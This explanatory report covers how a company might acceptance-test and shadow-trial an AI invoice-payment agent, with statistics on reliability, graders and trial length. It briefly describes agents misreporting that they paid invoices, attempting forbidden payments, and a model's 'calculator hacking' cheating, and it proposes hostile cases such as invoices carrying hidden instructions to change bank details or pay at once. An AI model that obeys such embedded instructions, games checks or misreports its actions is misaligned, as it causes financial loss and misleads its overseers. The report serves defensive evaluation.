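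In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the model using the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Those patients had 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

Epic reported in its own documents that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan its AUC was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

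At the alert threshold Wong and colleagues examined, the model would have raised an alarm in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It would have caught the other 843, so about seven in eight alarms would have been false. Doctors had failed to give timely antibiotics in only 183 of those 843 cases, so in most of the others the alarm would have added little to what they were already acting on.

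Epic reasonably objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Some of the difference may also come from how each side defined sepsis. But if the model works well only after local tuning, a hospital that relied on Epic's figures without knowing this would have expected too much. The Michigan study also shows that a buyer can check a supplier's product without seeing inside it, because Wong and colleagues needed only the model's scores and their own records of who had become ill.

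Results from one hospital system can't establish how the model performed elsewhere. Another hospital might have found an AUC of 0.75 or 0.55, and would have had to check the model on its own patients to find out.

### Four kinds of gap

The failures at PocketOS and in Michigan differ in what went unexamined, and the same differences would matter to the invoice company.

| Gap | A case | How it could happen with the invoice agent |
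|---|---|---|
| Untested combination | A task in staging, a stray token and an API without an undo | The agent may update supplier records and may pay invoices, so a forged email about new bank details leads it to pay a thief |
| Unstated assumption | Epic's model needed local tuning | The vendor measured errors with a clerk approving every payment, but the company requires approval only above €5,000 |
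| Test of the wrong thing | Railway's evaluations, if they covered only its own assistant | The vendor tested whether the agent copies totals correctly, and the company takes this to mean that it pays the right supplier |
| Test that no longer applies | Railway's API rules suited scripts that people had written for a known purpose | The company tested the agent in January, and the vendor replaced the model in March |

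Nobody can test every combination of an agent's permissions, because the number grows too quickly as permissions are added. An agent with five permissions has ten possible pairs, and an agent with ten has 45, before counting longer sequences. The invoice company could start with the sequences that end in money leaving the bank, then work backwards to everything that can influence the amount or the recipient. Only someone who can see all the permissions together can do this, usually the deployer.

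Noticing an unstated assumption requires information from two people who may never meet. The vendor's engineer knows that a clerk approved every payment in the test, but not that this customer no longer requires approval for every payment. The customer's finance director knows about the customer's rule but not how the vendor ran the test. Neither has a reason to mention what they know unless the vendor must write down the conditions of its test.

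A test of the wrong thing can do more harm than no test, because it leaves a real report with a good score on file. The finance director might ask questions if the file were empty, but probably won't if it contains a report showing that the agent copies 99.8% of totals correctly, especially if the report is titled "invoice accuracy".

Old tests are misleading for a different reason, because they may have been adequate when somebody ran them. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API had always carried out orders from programs that proved they had permission. That suited scripts that did the same thing every time. Then customers began giving agents access to the same API, and an agent might send an order that no person had planned. Railway hadn't changed the API, but its experience with scripts was no longer good evidence that the API was safe.

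Jenkins and colleagues ask who should watch for such changes, and who has the authority to withdraw an approval when an agent gets a new model or tool. For the invoice company, the answer depends partly on whether the vendor announces the change. If the vendor replaces the model in March without telling anyone, the clerks will keep relying on the January test.

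## Acceptance testing for one workflow

If the company documented its January test properly, it can run the same test on the new model in March. Most of the effort in an acceptance test goes into preparing that document. Someone has to decide what the agent should do, find invoices with known correct answers, and set a limit on mistakes. The vendor can help with all of this except supplying the correct answers.

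### What the agent must do, may do and must never do

"Handle exceptions sensibly" is useless as a requirement, because two people could watch the agent deal with a freight surcharge and disagree about whether it had. A tester can check "if an invoice includes a charge that no purchase order covers, leave it unpaid and send it to a clerk". The company's list might begin like this:

| Must do | May do | Must never do |
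|---|---|---|
| Compare every line with the purchase order and the delivery record | Look up a supplier's merger or change of name | Change a supplier's bank details |
| Pay a matching invoice once, in full, to the account on file | Ask a supplier for a missing order number | Pay more than €10,000 for one delivery without approval, in one payment or several |
| Send anything the rules don't cover to a clerk, unpaid | Suggest an answer to the clerk | Enter into a new commitment, or obey instructions found in an invoice |

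*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft written mainly for banks, proposes a similar exercise. The deployer states how independently the agent acts, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. Each statement implies a test the agent can fail. The draft ties these statements to one configuration, including the model version, harness, tools and credentials, so the invoice company should write those down too.

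The exercise may turn up rules that the company didn't know it had. For example, the senior clerk may always have paid surcharges under €50 without the finance director knowing. The director can adopt the habit as a rule, forbid it, or leave the question open and have the agent refer every such invoice to a clerk. Referral will probably be the correct answer for many of the eight awkward invoices a day. If the agent guesses and pays an invoice it should have referred, it should fail that test case, even if the clerk would have paid the invoice too.

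*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models build agents, includes a similar task. The finished agent must review 60 supplier invoices and flag those that a person should check. The builder isn't told the rule for flagging and sees no examples of several kinds of fault, so they have to learn the rule by questioning the customer. A vendor's engineer who sets up the invoice agent is in roughly the same position.

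### Drawing cases from past records

The archive holds about 100,000 invoices from the past year. To test the agent on ordinary work, the company can use a random sample of routine invoices from all twelve months. Exceptional invoices are scarce, so for those the company should start with every invoice that a clerk had to think about. The records may not label them, but long delays, credit notes and reversed payments can help identify them.

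The clerks' original decisions weren't necessarily right. If nobody noticed that the company had paid an invoice twice, the archive shows two payments. Two clerks should therefore decide each exceptional case separately, without seeing the original outcome, and then compare answers. Some disagreement is normal even among experts with a written marking scheme. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked AI models' accounting work against 1,687 criteria and agreed unanimously on 89% of them. If the two clerks disagree about an invoice, a rule is probably missing.

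Published tests contain wrong answers too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a well-known customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

The archive will contain few hostile cases, so somebody has to invent them. These might include a forged email with new bank details, a PDF with a hidden instruction to pay at once, and a €12,000 bill split into two of €6,000. Hsu and colleagues also recommend testing unintentional breakdowns, such as a failed network connection, inconsistent data or a clerk who is slow to respond. They also want cases near the limit of the agent's authority, so the set should include invoices for €9,999 and €10,001.

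### A copy of the company's systems

The agent should take this test in a sandbox with a working mailbox, supplier records, purchase orders, delivery records and a payment system that isn't connected to the bank. *Anchor* (2026) shows that this is feasible with ordinary business software. Its benchmark runs 300 tasks in Odoo, a widely used open-source system for orders, stock and invoices, and gives each task a fresh database. Without that reset, a payment the agent makes in case 12 could turn case 40 into a duplicate.

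A fresh database still needs the past records that the test cases depend on. For example, when the merged supplier resends a paid invoice under a new supplier number, the agent can't find the duplicate unless the sandbox contains the earlier payment under the old number. The sandbox should also show the records as they stood on the day the invoice arrived. If it includes the credit note that the supplier sent three weeks later, the agent can look up the answer.

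Real records also change while people are using them. In an invoice-matching task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the agent compares six supplier invoices with orders and delivery records. During the task, the benchmark corrects one delivery record for rejected goods, so an invoice that used to match no longer does. In another version, the first attempt to post an invoice returns only the word "submitted", and the agent has to check the ledger to find out what happened. Both could easily happen in an accounts department.

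No sandbox matches the live systems exactly. Hsu and colleagues want every result to come with a list of known differences in tools, data, permissions and response times. For example, the live payment system might take a minute to confirm a payment, while the copy confirms it instantly. An agent that never had to wait in the test might assume the payment had failed and send it again.

### Grading what the agent changed

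An agent can report that it has paid an invoice when it hasn't, or write a courteous email about an invoice after paying the wrong supplier. The test therefore has to compare the records after each case with what they should be. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) did this for 507 business tasks, such as changing orders and updating insurance claims. A task passed only if there were no wrong, missing or extra changes. Many failed attempts had ended normally after the agent made a valid change to the records, so ending normally was poor evidence of success.

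Acceptance tests need to cover the agent's actions as well as the final records. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) also requires the agent to make certain checks before it changes anything, and tests for attempts at forbidden actions. If the invoice agent tries to pay €12,000 without approval and the payment system blocks it, the records will be correct, but the company would still want to know about the attempt.

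For cases that need judgement, *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) compares the agent's approval decision, the rule it cites and any missing information it asks for with a reference answer. This helps distinguish an agent that refers a surcharge because no purchase order covers it from one that refers it because it misread the total.

| Case | Correct final records | Required message | What fails the case anyway |
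|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: everything matches | One payment, right amount, right account | None | Any change to the supplier's record |
| Exceptional: merged supplier resends a paid invoice | No new payment; invoice in a clerk's queue | Identifies the earlier payment | An attempted payment, even if the system blocked it |
| Hostile: hidden text gives new bank details | Bank details unchanged; invoice in a clerk's queue | Warns the clerk about the text | Any attempt to edit the bank details |

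### Setting the pass marks first

The company should set its pass marks before anyone runs the test. Otherwise people will be tempted to fit the mark to the result, for example by choosing 95% after the agent scores 96%. Hsu and colleagues want minimum results set in advance and reported separately. Under their scheme, a failed safety minimum blocks approval however good the average is.

The cost of each mistake is a sensible basis for the marks. Suppose a wrong payment costs €1,000 on average after recoveries, and an unnecessary referral costs €8 of a clerk's time. The company could then accept up to 125 unnecessary referrals to avoid one wrong payment. It would still need a limit on referrals, because an agent that referred every case would make no wrong payments but would be useless.

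The volume of invoices matters as much as the cost of each error. If the agent wrongly pays 0.1% of a year's 98,000 routine invoices, it makes 98 wrong payments, worth €98,000. If it wrongly pays 1% of the 2,000 awkward ones, it makes 20, worth €20,000. Routine invoices therefore account for most of the loss even when their pass mark is ten times as strict. For hostile cases, the obvious pass mark is zero failures, because a thief who finds one weakness will use it again.

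### How many cases are enough

Suppose the agent gets through n independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

An agent that handles one day's eight awkward invoices without a failure might still get up to 31% of such invoices wrong. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure among the eight more than 95% of the time. If the agent handles fifty cases without a failure, the upper bound falls to 5.8%.

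| To show a failure rate below | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | Working days of awkward invoices for a clean run | Working days of routine invoices for a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 8 | 1 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 38 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 375 | 8 |

The company can therefore test against both pass marks, 0.1% for routine invoices and 1% for awkward ones. Eight days of records contain enough routine invoices, though a sample from the whole year is better, and 38 days contain enough awkward ones. Showing an error rate below 0.1% on awkward invoices would take a year and a half of records, and the company's rules would probably have changed by then. The company therefore can't realistically check a vendor's promise of that accuracy on awkward invoices before launch.

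Requiring a test with no failures can reject a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the maximum the company will accept, would complete 2,995 cases without a failure only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject such an agent. The company must choose the number of cases and the number of failures allowed before testing, because adding cases after a failure until the result looks acceptable makes the bound meaningless.

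### Running the same case again

An agent may handle the same invoice correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, because a model's output varies from run to run. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, proposed a measure of this consistency called pass^k. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on a task will succeed eight times in a row only 66% of the time (0.95^8). The older measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It suits work where somebody can discard the failures, such as writing a computer program that can be tested. For payments, pass^k is the better measure, because a company can't simply discard a wrong payment after sending it.

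To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each case n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that case is

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only successes. If a case succeeds in nine runs out of ten and k is 8, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and nine of them avoid the failure, so the estimate is 20%. Simply raising the observed 90% to the eighth power would give 43%, but that shortcut overstates reliability on average. One case gives a very rough estimate either way, which is why the tester averages over all of them.

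In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt, but its average chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts at the same task (pass^8) was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have succeeded reliably on some tasks and hardly ever on others.

More recent models are better, but they still don't reliably repeat their successes. Li, Ko and colleagues tested 18 models on 507 tasks, running each task 20 times with each model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and Kimi K3 on 57.4%, a gap of nine points. When a task counted only if all 20 attempts succeeded, Claude scored 47.5% and Kimi 17.6%, and the gap grew to 30 points. A buyer who compared only single runs would have badly underestimated the difference in reliability.

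Benchek and colleagues found even less consistency in accounting work, some of which involved posting invoices and suppliers' bills. No model exceeded 2.6% on pass^8. The test was strict because tasks averaged nearly 14 criteria and the agent had to meet all of them in all eight attempts. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved only slightly overall, while accuracy had risen much faster. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in their customer-service tests. None of these studies includes the models released this autumn, which may well do better.

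Repeated runs are most useful for sorting cases by how reliably the agent handles them. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) divides tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent attempted 32 cases five times each. It always passed 15, always failed one and varied on the other 16. If the invoice agent always fails on suppliers that have merged, the company can send those invoices to a clerk. An invoice that the agent gets right four times in five is more dangerous, because a single test run probably won't reveal the problem.

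Extra runs do little for the overall failure rate, however. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the uncertainty in an average score into two parts. With M cases and N runs of each,

variance of the average = (variance between cases + average run-to-run variance / N) / M

Repeating the same test cases reduces only the error from variation between runs, while adding new cases also reduces the error from differences between cases. Suppose the agent always handles 80% of awkward invoices correctly, never handles 10% correctly, and gets the other 10% right half the time, for an average of 85%. If the company uses 1,000 runs to test 100 invoices ten times each, the margin of error is about plus or minus 6.4 percentage points. If it tests 1,000 different invoices once each, the margin is about 2.2 points. The best plan is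 probably to run every case once and then repeat the exceptional and hostile ones.

A few runs prove little about how reliably an agent handles a single case. Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), a practical guide for developers, suggests running each query eight times and setting a threshold such as 85%, so seven successes out of eight are enough. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time would pass about 37% of the time. (Red Hat calls this check "pass@k", which usually means something else.) To compare two agents, a tester may need to repeat a large test many times. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), earlier research on 500 coding tasks found that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each task, and a one-point improvement about 36.

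Testers also have to decide which failures count. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and excludes runs where the equipment broke down, such as when the sandbox crashed. That is reasonable for comparing models, but the invoice company is buying the whole product. It can discard a run if the sandbox crashes, but it should count the run as an agent failure if the vendor's harness crashes halfway through a payment.

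### When another model does the grading

A simple program can check whether the right amount went to the right account. It is much worse at judging whether an email gives the supplier the correct reason for a rejection, so companies often have another AI model grade these emails. The grader also makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of good messages it passes.

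Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flags 8% of the agent's messages. Those flags include most of the real failures plus 5% of the good messages. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

true failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
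= (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1)
= 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%

The grader flags 80 out of 1,000 messages, but 48 of those flags are false alarms. About 35 messages are actually wrong, and the grader catches 32 of them. Without the correction, the company would estimate the agent's error rate at 8% instead of about 3.5%.

To use the formula, the company needs to measure the grader's accuracy on a sample of messages labelled by people. The sample adds uncertainty. If the grader assesses 1,000 messages and people have labelled 100 bad messages and 100 good ones, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval from zero to about 8%. Labelling 1,000 good messages instead of 100 narrows the interval to between 1% and 6%. The good messages matter more here because most flags are false alarms.

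When failures are rare, most of the flags from even an excellent grader can be false. The grader that Benchek and colleagues chose agreed with the human majority on 97% of criteria. By their counts, it caught 96.8% of failures and passed 97.4% of good work. If only 0.5% of the invoice agent's messages were wrong, that grader would flag about 3% of all messages, and five in six of those flags would be false.

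The correction can also go badly wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader by adding its sensitivity and specificity and subtracting one, so a perfect grader scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. The grader in the invoice example scores a high 0.85. But on biology questions, Fiedler found that one grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. The correction is unstable with a grader that weak, and using measurements from one model's answers to correct another model's results can reverse a comparison between them. The company should therefore label new messages if the vendor changes the model.

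None of this shows which messages were graded wrongly. An estimated rate is fine for polite emails to suppliers. For payments, comparing the records directly is safer and cheaper, and a person can look at every failure.

### Who writes, runs and signs

The division of labour below would suit the invoice company. In IMDA's example, the clerks took no part in testing before launch, but here they supply the answers.

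| Part of the test | Who writes it | Who runs or checks it | Who signs it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Accounts manager and senior clerk | Vendor says which ones the agent can support | Finance director |
| Routine and exceptional cases | Two clerks, working separately | Internal auditor checks a sample and keeps the final set | Accounts manager |
| Hostile cases | Security team or hired testers | The same people | Head of security |
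| Sandbox | IT department and vendor | IT department | Head of IT |
| Pass marks and final result | Finance director sets the marks | IT department runs the test; auditor compares the result with the marks | Finance director |

Whoever configures the agent should not control the final test cases. Red Hat recommends that the agent's author own the test queries, which makes sense for a developer's nightly checks because the author knows when a query is out of date. In an acceptance test, however, this would let the vendor's engineer choose the cases used to judge the engineer's own work. A company too small to have an auditor can give control of the final cases to any competent person who has no part in setting up the agent.

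The finance director signs last because they can accept a loss on the company's behalf. *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, similarly recommends that subject experts and business owners review high-risk changes, while low-risk ones pass through automatic checks. The signature should apply to the configuration the company tested and come with a list of the cases the agent failed.

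### How companies evaluate agents at present

Few teams seem to work this way. Pan and colleagues' *Measuring Agents in Production* focuses on the 86 systems in its survey that were in production or on trial, and on 20 case studies. In 15 of the case studies, the team had no prepared set of tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in live use. The other five teams had built their own sets, one from scratch with experts and four from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling data.

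Only 31 of the study's respondents answered the question about checking methods, and they could choose more than one. Of these, 74% used human checking, 52% used a model as a grader, and 42% used fixed rules. All the case-study teams that used a model grader combined it with human review, typically by sending low-confidence results to experts and spot-checking some of the others.

These teams may have been less careless than they appear from the numbers. Most of the agents ran for ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in, and in the case studies people often approved the final action. If an expert reads every output, a missing acceptance test does less harm than it would with an agent that makes payments on its own. The study ended in November 2025 and drew its respondents largely from the researchers' own networks and events, so practice may differ elsewhere or have changed since.

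van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in companies from start-ups to large corporations. Their methods ranged from informal "vibe checks" to organised evaluation. Many collected results but couldn't turn them into improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the retrieval of documents or the model. van der Maden and colleagues also summarise a study at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Teams there spent about 77% of their evaluation effort on manual testing, only 36% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 47% chose their measures ad hoc.

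The interviewers defend informal checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems. That is fair while a team is still deciding what good output looks like, and the invoice company's clerks should try out the agent before they write any requirements. But informal checks aren't enough to justify letting it pay people. If a clerk looks at 20 results and likes them all, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The company also doesn't have to diagnose each failure before it rejects the agent. It can give the vendor the logs and ask for another version.

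At a Singapore meeting of more than 100 members of the AI Verify Foundation's community, one takeaway was that benchmarks are better for testing an agent's components than its final use. Another was that companies should log every step from the first day.

### How a passed test can mislead

The 3/n bound holds only if the test cases resemble future invoices. If the company drew them all from spring, the test contains no year-end rebates. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, so running each spring invoice fifty times would only give a more precise error rate for spring invoices. The bound means little for hostile cases, because a thief chooses the attack after finding out what works. Even 299 failed attacks don't show that the next one has less than a 1% chance of succeeding.

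The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the company's 300 awkward invoices come from 30 suppliers, ten from each. If the agent can read one invoice from a supplier, it can probably read the other nine, so those nine add less information than invoices from nine new suppliers would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 invoices count as about 55 independent ones, and a test with no failures supports a failure rate below roughly 5%, not 1%. The remedy is to choose fewer invoices from each of more suppliers.

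Repeated attempts at the test can let an inadequate agent pass by luck. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 299 cases without a mistake. If the vendor submits ten such versions and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The problem is worse if the engineer has seen the failed cases and can add an instruction for each one without improving the agent on anything else. The company should let the vendor practise on one set of cases and keep another hidden. Once the vendor has seen the hidden cases, the company needs new ones, and at eight a day it takes 38 working days to collect 299. AWS warns that teams often create a test set once and never refresh it, so the scores stay good while new kinds of failure go unnoticed.

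Unwritten rules are the hardest to deal with. Two clerks who have worked together for years may share an assumption without thinking to mention it. If both know that one supplier always bills the second half of a delivery separately, both will mark its second bill as payable, and the agent will fail that case with nothing in the manual to explain why. The company at least learns the rule from that failure, but testing on past invoices can't uncover a rule that none of them needed. The next supplier to merge may send something unlike anything in the archive, and the company will see how the agent handles it only in a trial on live work.

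## Shadow-mode trials on live work

Shadow mode lets the company run that trial without letting the agent pay anyone. The agent processes each invoice as it arrives, but the software around it logs the payments, emails and record changes the agent attempts without carrying them out. The clerks process the same invoices as usual, and somebody then compares the two sets of results.

The acceptance test used invoices whose outcomes people already knew. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that keep computer services running, notes that replaying past records "retains hindsight" however realistic the records are. The survey ranks shadow mode above replay and sandbox tests, and below a small live release in which the agent has narrow, reversible powers. It also says that nobody should claim more for an agent than is supported by the highest of these stages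 it has been through.

### What happens to one invoice

Suppose a bill for €3,200 arrives at 9:40. The mailbox sends one copy to the agent and another to the clerks' queue. The agent looks up the purchase order, the delivery record and earlier payments in the live systems, using a read-only login. When it decides to pay, the connector to the payment system blocks the instruction and logs the amount, the account and the time. A clerk pays the bill that afternoon without having seen the agent's answer.

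If the agent starts after the clerk has paid an invoice, it will find the payment in the ledger and reasonably report a duplicate. So the agent has to work before the clerk pays, or see the records as they stood when the invoice arrived.

AWS makes shadow testing the last of four layers of testing, after tests of single components, combined components and the whole workflow. On its five-level maturity scale, shadow testing becomes standard at the third level. At the fourth, a company repeats it for every significant release and uses step-by-step traces to investigate each divergence. AWS lists skipping shadow testing as a common mistake, because the agent then goes live without anyone knowing how it behaves on edge cases.

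If a vendor says it has run a shadow trial, the company should ask what the agent was allowed to change. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, part of its documentation for agents that automate work on software projects, separates three steps. A workflow starts in report-only mode. In staged mode, people preview the agent's proposed changes. In shadow evaluation, the agent makes real changes to a disposable copy. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, uses "shadow" for output that is recorded but not delivered. The invoice trial fits CHAP's definition and is closer to GitHub's staged mode than to its shadow evaluation.

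### When the agent and the clerk disagree

The simplest way to score the trial, counting every disagreement as the agent's mistake, can penalize an invoice agent for being right, because the clerk may be wrong. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026), which describes a system that helps home-care agencies fill vacant shifts, compared AI models by how often they agreed with the live agent's recorded decisions. A model that avoided one of the live agent's mistakes would lose marks by that measure.

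As in the acceptance test, two people who hadn't handled the invoice could judge each disagreement, but this time without knowing which answer was the agent's. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) used a similar procedure for disputed labels in test data, with two adjudicators judging each case separately and then discussing it. Neither had experience of the subjects involved, but an accounts department should choose people with relevant experience.

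Sometimes the test setup is at fault, not the clerk or the agent. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes a shadow trial in a factory and distinguishes agent failures, mistakes in the test setup and inconclusive evidence. In the invoice trial, the agent's read-only login might not give it access to the folder where the warehouse keeps its delivery notes. The agent would then refer invoices that a clerk could pay, and the right response would be to fix the login.

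Over 38 working days, the company receives 304 awkward invoices. Suppose the agent and the clerk disagree on 24 of them, and the reviewers find the agent wrong on nine, the clerk wrong on 11 and can't decide about four. Counting every disagreement against the agent gives a failure rate of 7.9%. Counting only the nine gives 3.0%, or 4.3% if the agent was also wrong on the four undecided cases. All three rates exceed a 1% pass mark, but the company has also found 11 mistakes by its clerk.

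The other 280 invoices need some checking too, because the agent and the clerk can make the same mistake. If the reviewers check 50 of them at random and find nothing wrong, the 280 could still contain as many as 14 shared mistakes. To hold the agent to a 1% limit, the company would have to review all 280.

Sometimes the right answer only becomes known later, when a supplier complains or sends a credit note. GitHub recommends saving the agent's prediction when it is made, so that nobody has to reconstruct it from logs, and recording where each later correction came from and whether that source is trustworthy. A supplier's credit note is good evidence of an overpayment, but an automatic change to the ledger may not be evidence of anything.

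### After the first intercepted payment

An agent works in steps, and each step depends on the result of the last, whereas ordinary software that classifies invoices can stop once it has given its answer. After making a payment, the invoice agent would expect a reference number, enter it in the ledger and email the supplier.

In shadow mode no payment is made, so the software has no real reference number to return. If it returns nothing, the agent may treat the payment as failed and try again. If it returns an invented number, the agent may look in the ledger, find no payment and report a fault. From then on, the agent is partly reacting to conditions that exist only in the trial.

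The company can get round this by simulating the missing replies. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends running the agent's full plan against read-only connections or "mocked" ones, which return plausible answers without doing anything. The company can then see the later steps, but the test is only as realistic as the simulation. As in the sandbox, the company won't see how the agent handles a delay if the mocked payment system confirms instantly.

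OpenAI has measured how much such differences can matter. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off real ChatGPT conversations after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the results to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a kind of cheating called "calculator hacking". The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

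Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test and live environments. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The study used ordinary chats without attachments, while an invoice agent depends much more heavily on its tools.

An agent can write data during a shadow trial if it works in a copy of the live system. Adaptive, which sells accounting software to construction firms, describes its version in *No Blind Spots*. Every night at 03:00 UTC, it replaces its shadow database with a fresh copy of the live one. Both systems receive the same emailed bills, but the shadow system can't send notifications or write to outside software such as QuickBooks. The agent can therefore save a bill and read back what it saved.

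The copy can be up to 24 hours old, which Adaptive accepts because it is testing accuracy, not urgent transactions. At the invoice company, a delivery recorded this morning would be missing from the copy until tomorrow, so the agent might refer an invoice that the clerk could pay. The nightly copy also overwrites the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly changes a supplier's record on Monday, the clerk's version replaces it before Tuesday, so the trial never shows how the error would have affected Tuesday's invoices.

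The company can also avoid the problem by ending the run after the agent's first consequential action and judging only that action. For most invoices, that action is to pay, send back or refer, which is the decision that matters most. Until then, the agent has seen only real data. Williams and colleagues similarly generated only the next reply, and in early experiments they found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

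| Method | What the agent meets after it tries to pay | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated replies | An invented confirmation | Real delays and errors, and any response the simulation leaves out |
| Cloned system | A confirmation from a copy | The bank, the suppliers, records newer than the copy, and mistakes that build up over days |
| First consequential action only | Nothing, because the run ends | Ledger entries, emails and recovery from a failed payment |

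GitHub considers staged mode sufficient when the main risk is a bad decision, and recommends shadow evaluation when writing to the system also needs testing, for example to see whether the system prevents duplicates. Paying the merged supplier twice was a bad decision, while paying twice because the first confirmation arrived late is a fault in the writing. The invoice company could judge the first action on every live invoice and run a smaller number of invoices through a clone.

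None of these methods can produce a supplier's reply to an email the supplier never received. If the agent asks for a missing order number and the clerk asked the same question, the agent can use the supplier's answer to the clerk. Otherwise, the agent's trial on that case has to end there.

### How long the trial has to run

Handling 299 exceptional invoices without a failure is enough to show a failure rate below 1%. At eight a day, a live trial takes 38 working days to collect that many, whereas an archive can supply them at once. If the company decides beforehand to allow one failure, it needs 473 cases, or 60 working days. Routine invoices don't limit the trial's length, because 14,896 of them arrive in 38 working days.

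Those counts apply to one version of the agent. If the vendor changes the agent's instructions after 20 days, the 160 exceptional invoices it has already handled are evidence about the old version. The company can replay them on the new version, but they no longer count as live cases.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) followed this rule in a trial of a program that checks an agent's output. On its first day in shadow mode, the checker wrongly flagged a repeated star-rating field as a fault. The developers corrected the checking rule that day before starting the official trial, which ran for 26 days without an alarm. That result is still compatible with a false alarm on up to 11% of days. Because the checker flagged nothing, the trial also couldn't show whether it would catch a real fault.

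Rare events are a harder problem. If an event happens r times a year on average, at random over 250 working days, the chance that a 38-day trial includes at least one is

1 − e^(−38r/250)

| How often the event happens | Chance of seeing it in 38 days | Trial needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Once a week | Over 99% | 15 working days |
| Once a month | 84% | 63 working days |
| Once a quarter | 46% | 188 working days |
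| Once a year | 14% | Three years |

A single example of an event also gives little evidence of how reliably the agent handles it. Collecting 299 examples of an annual event would take 299 years. Many annual events, such as year-end rebates, happen at fixed times, so a 38-day trial may miss them.

tianpan.co's *Shadow to Autopilot*, another practitioner's post, argues for measuring a shadow period by coverage and not by days, meaning whether the trial has included every important kind of case. The invoice company could list the kinds of invoice it expects in a year and tick them off as they arrive. It would then have to test the missing ones in the sandbox or leave them to the clerks.

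### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals call this kind of test a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) defines it as integrating an AI system, without affecting patient care, into the systems where it will operate. The results can differ greatly from those on past records.

*The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) tested a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. Its AUC had been 0.90 but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than random guessing. The pattern of patients' ages and affected sides differed from the earlier data, and the image format had changed. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. More testing on the old images would not have revealed the format change. An invoice agent could have the same problem when a large supplier changes its billing software.

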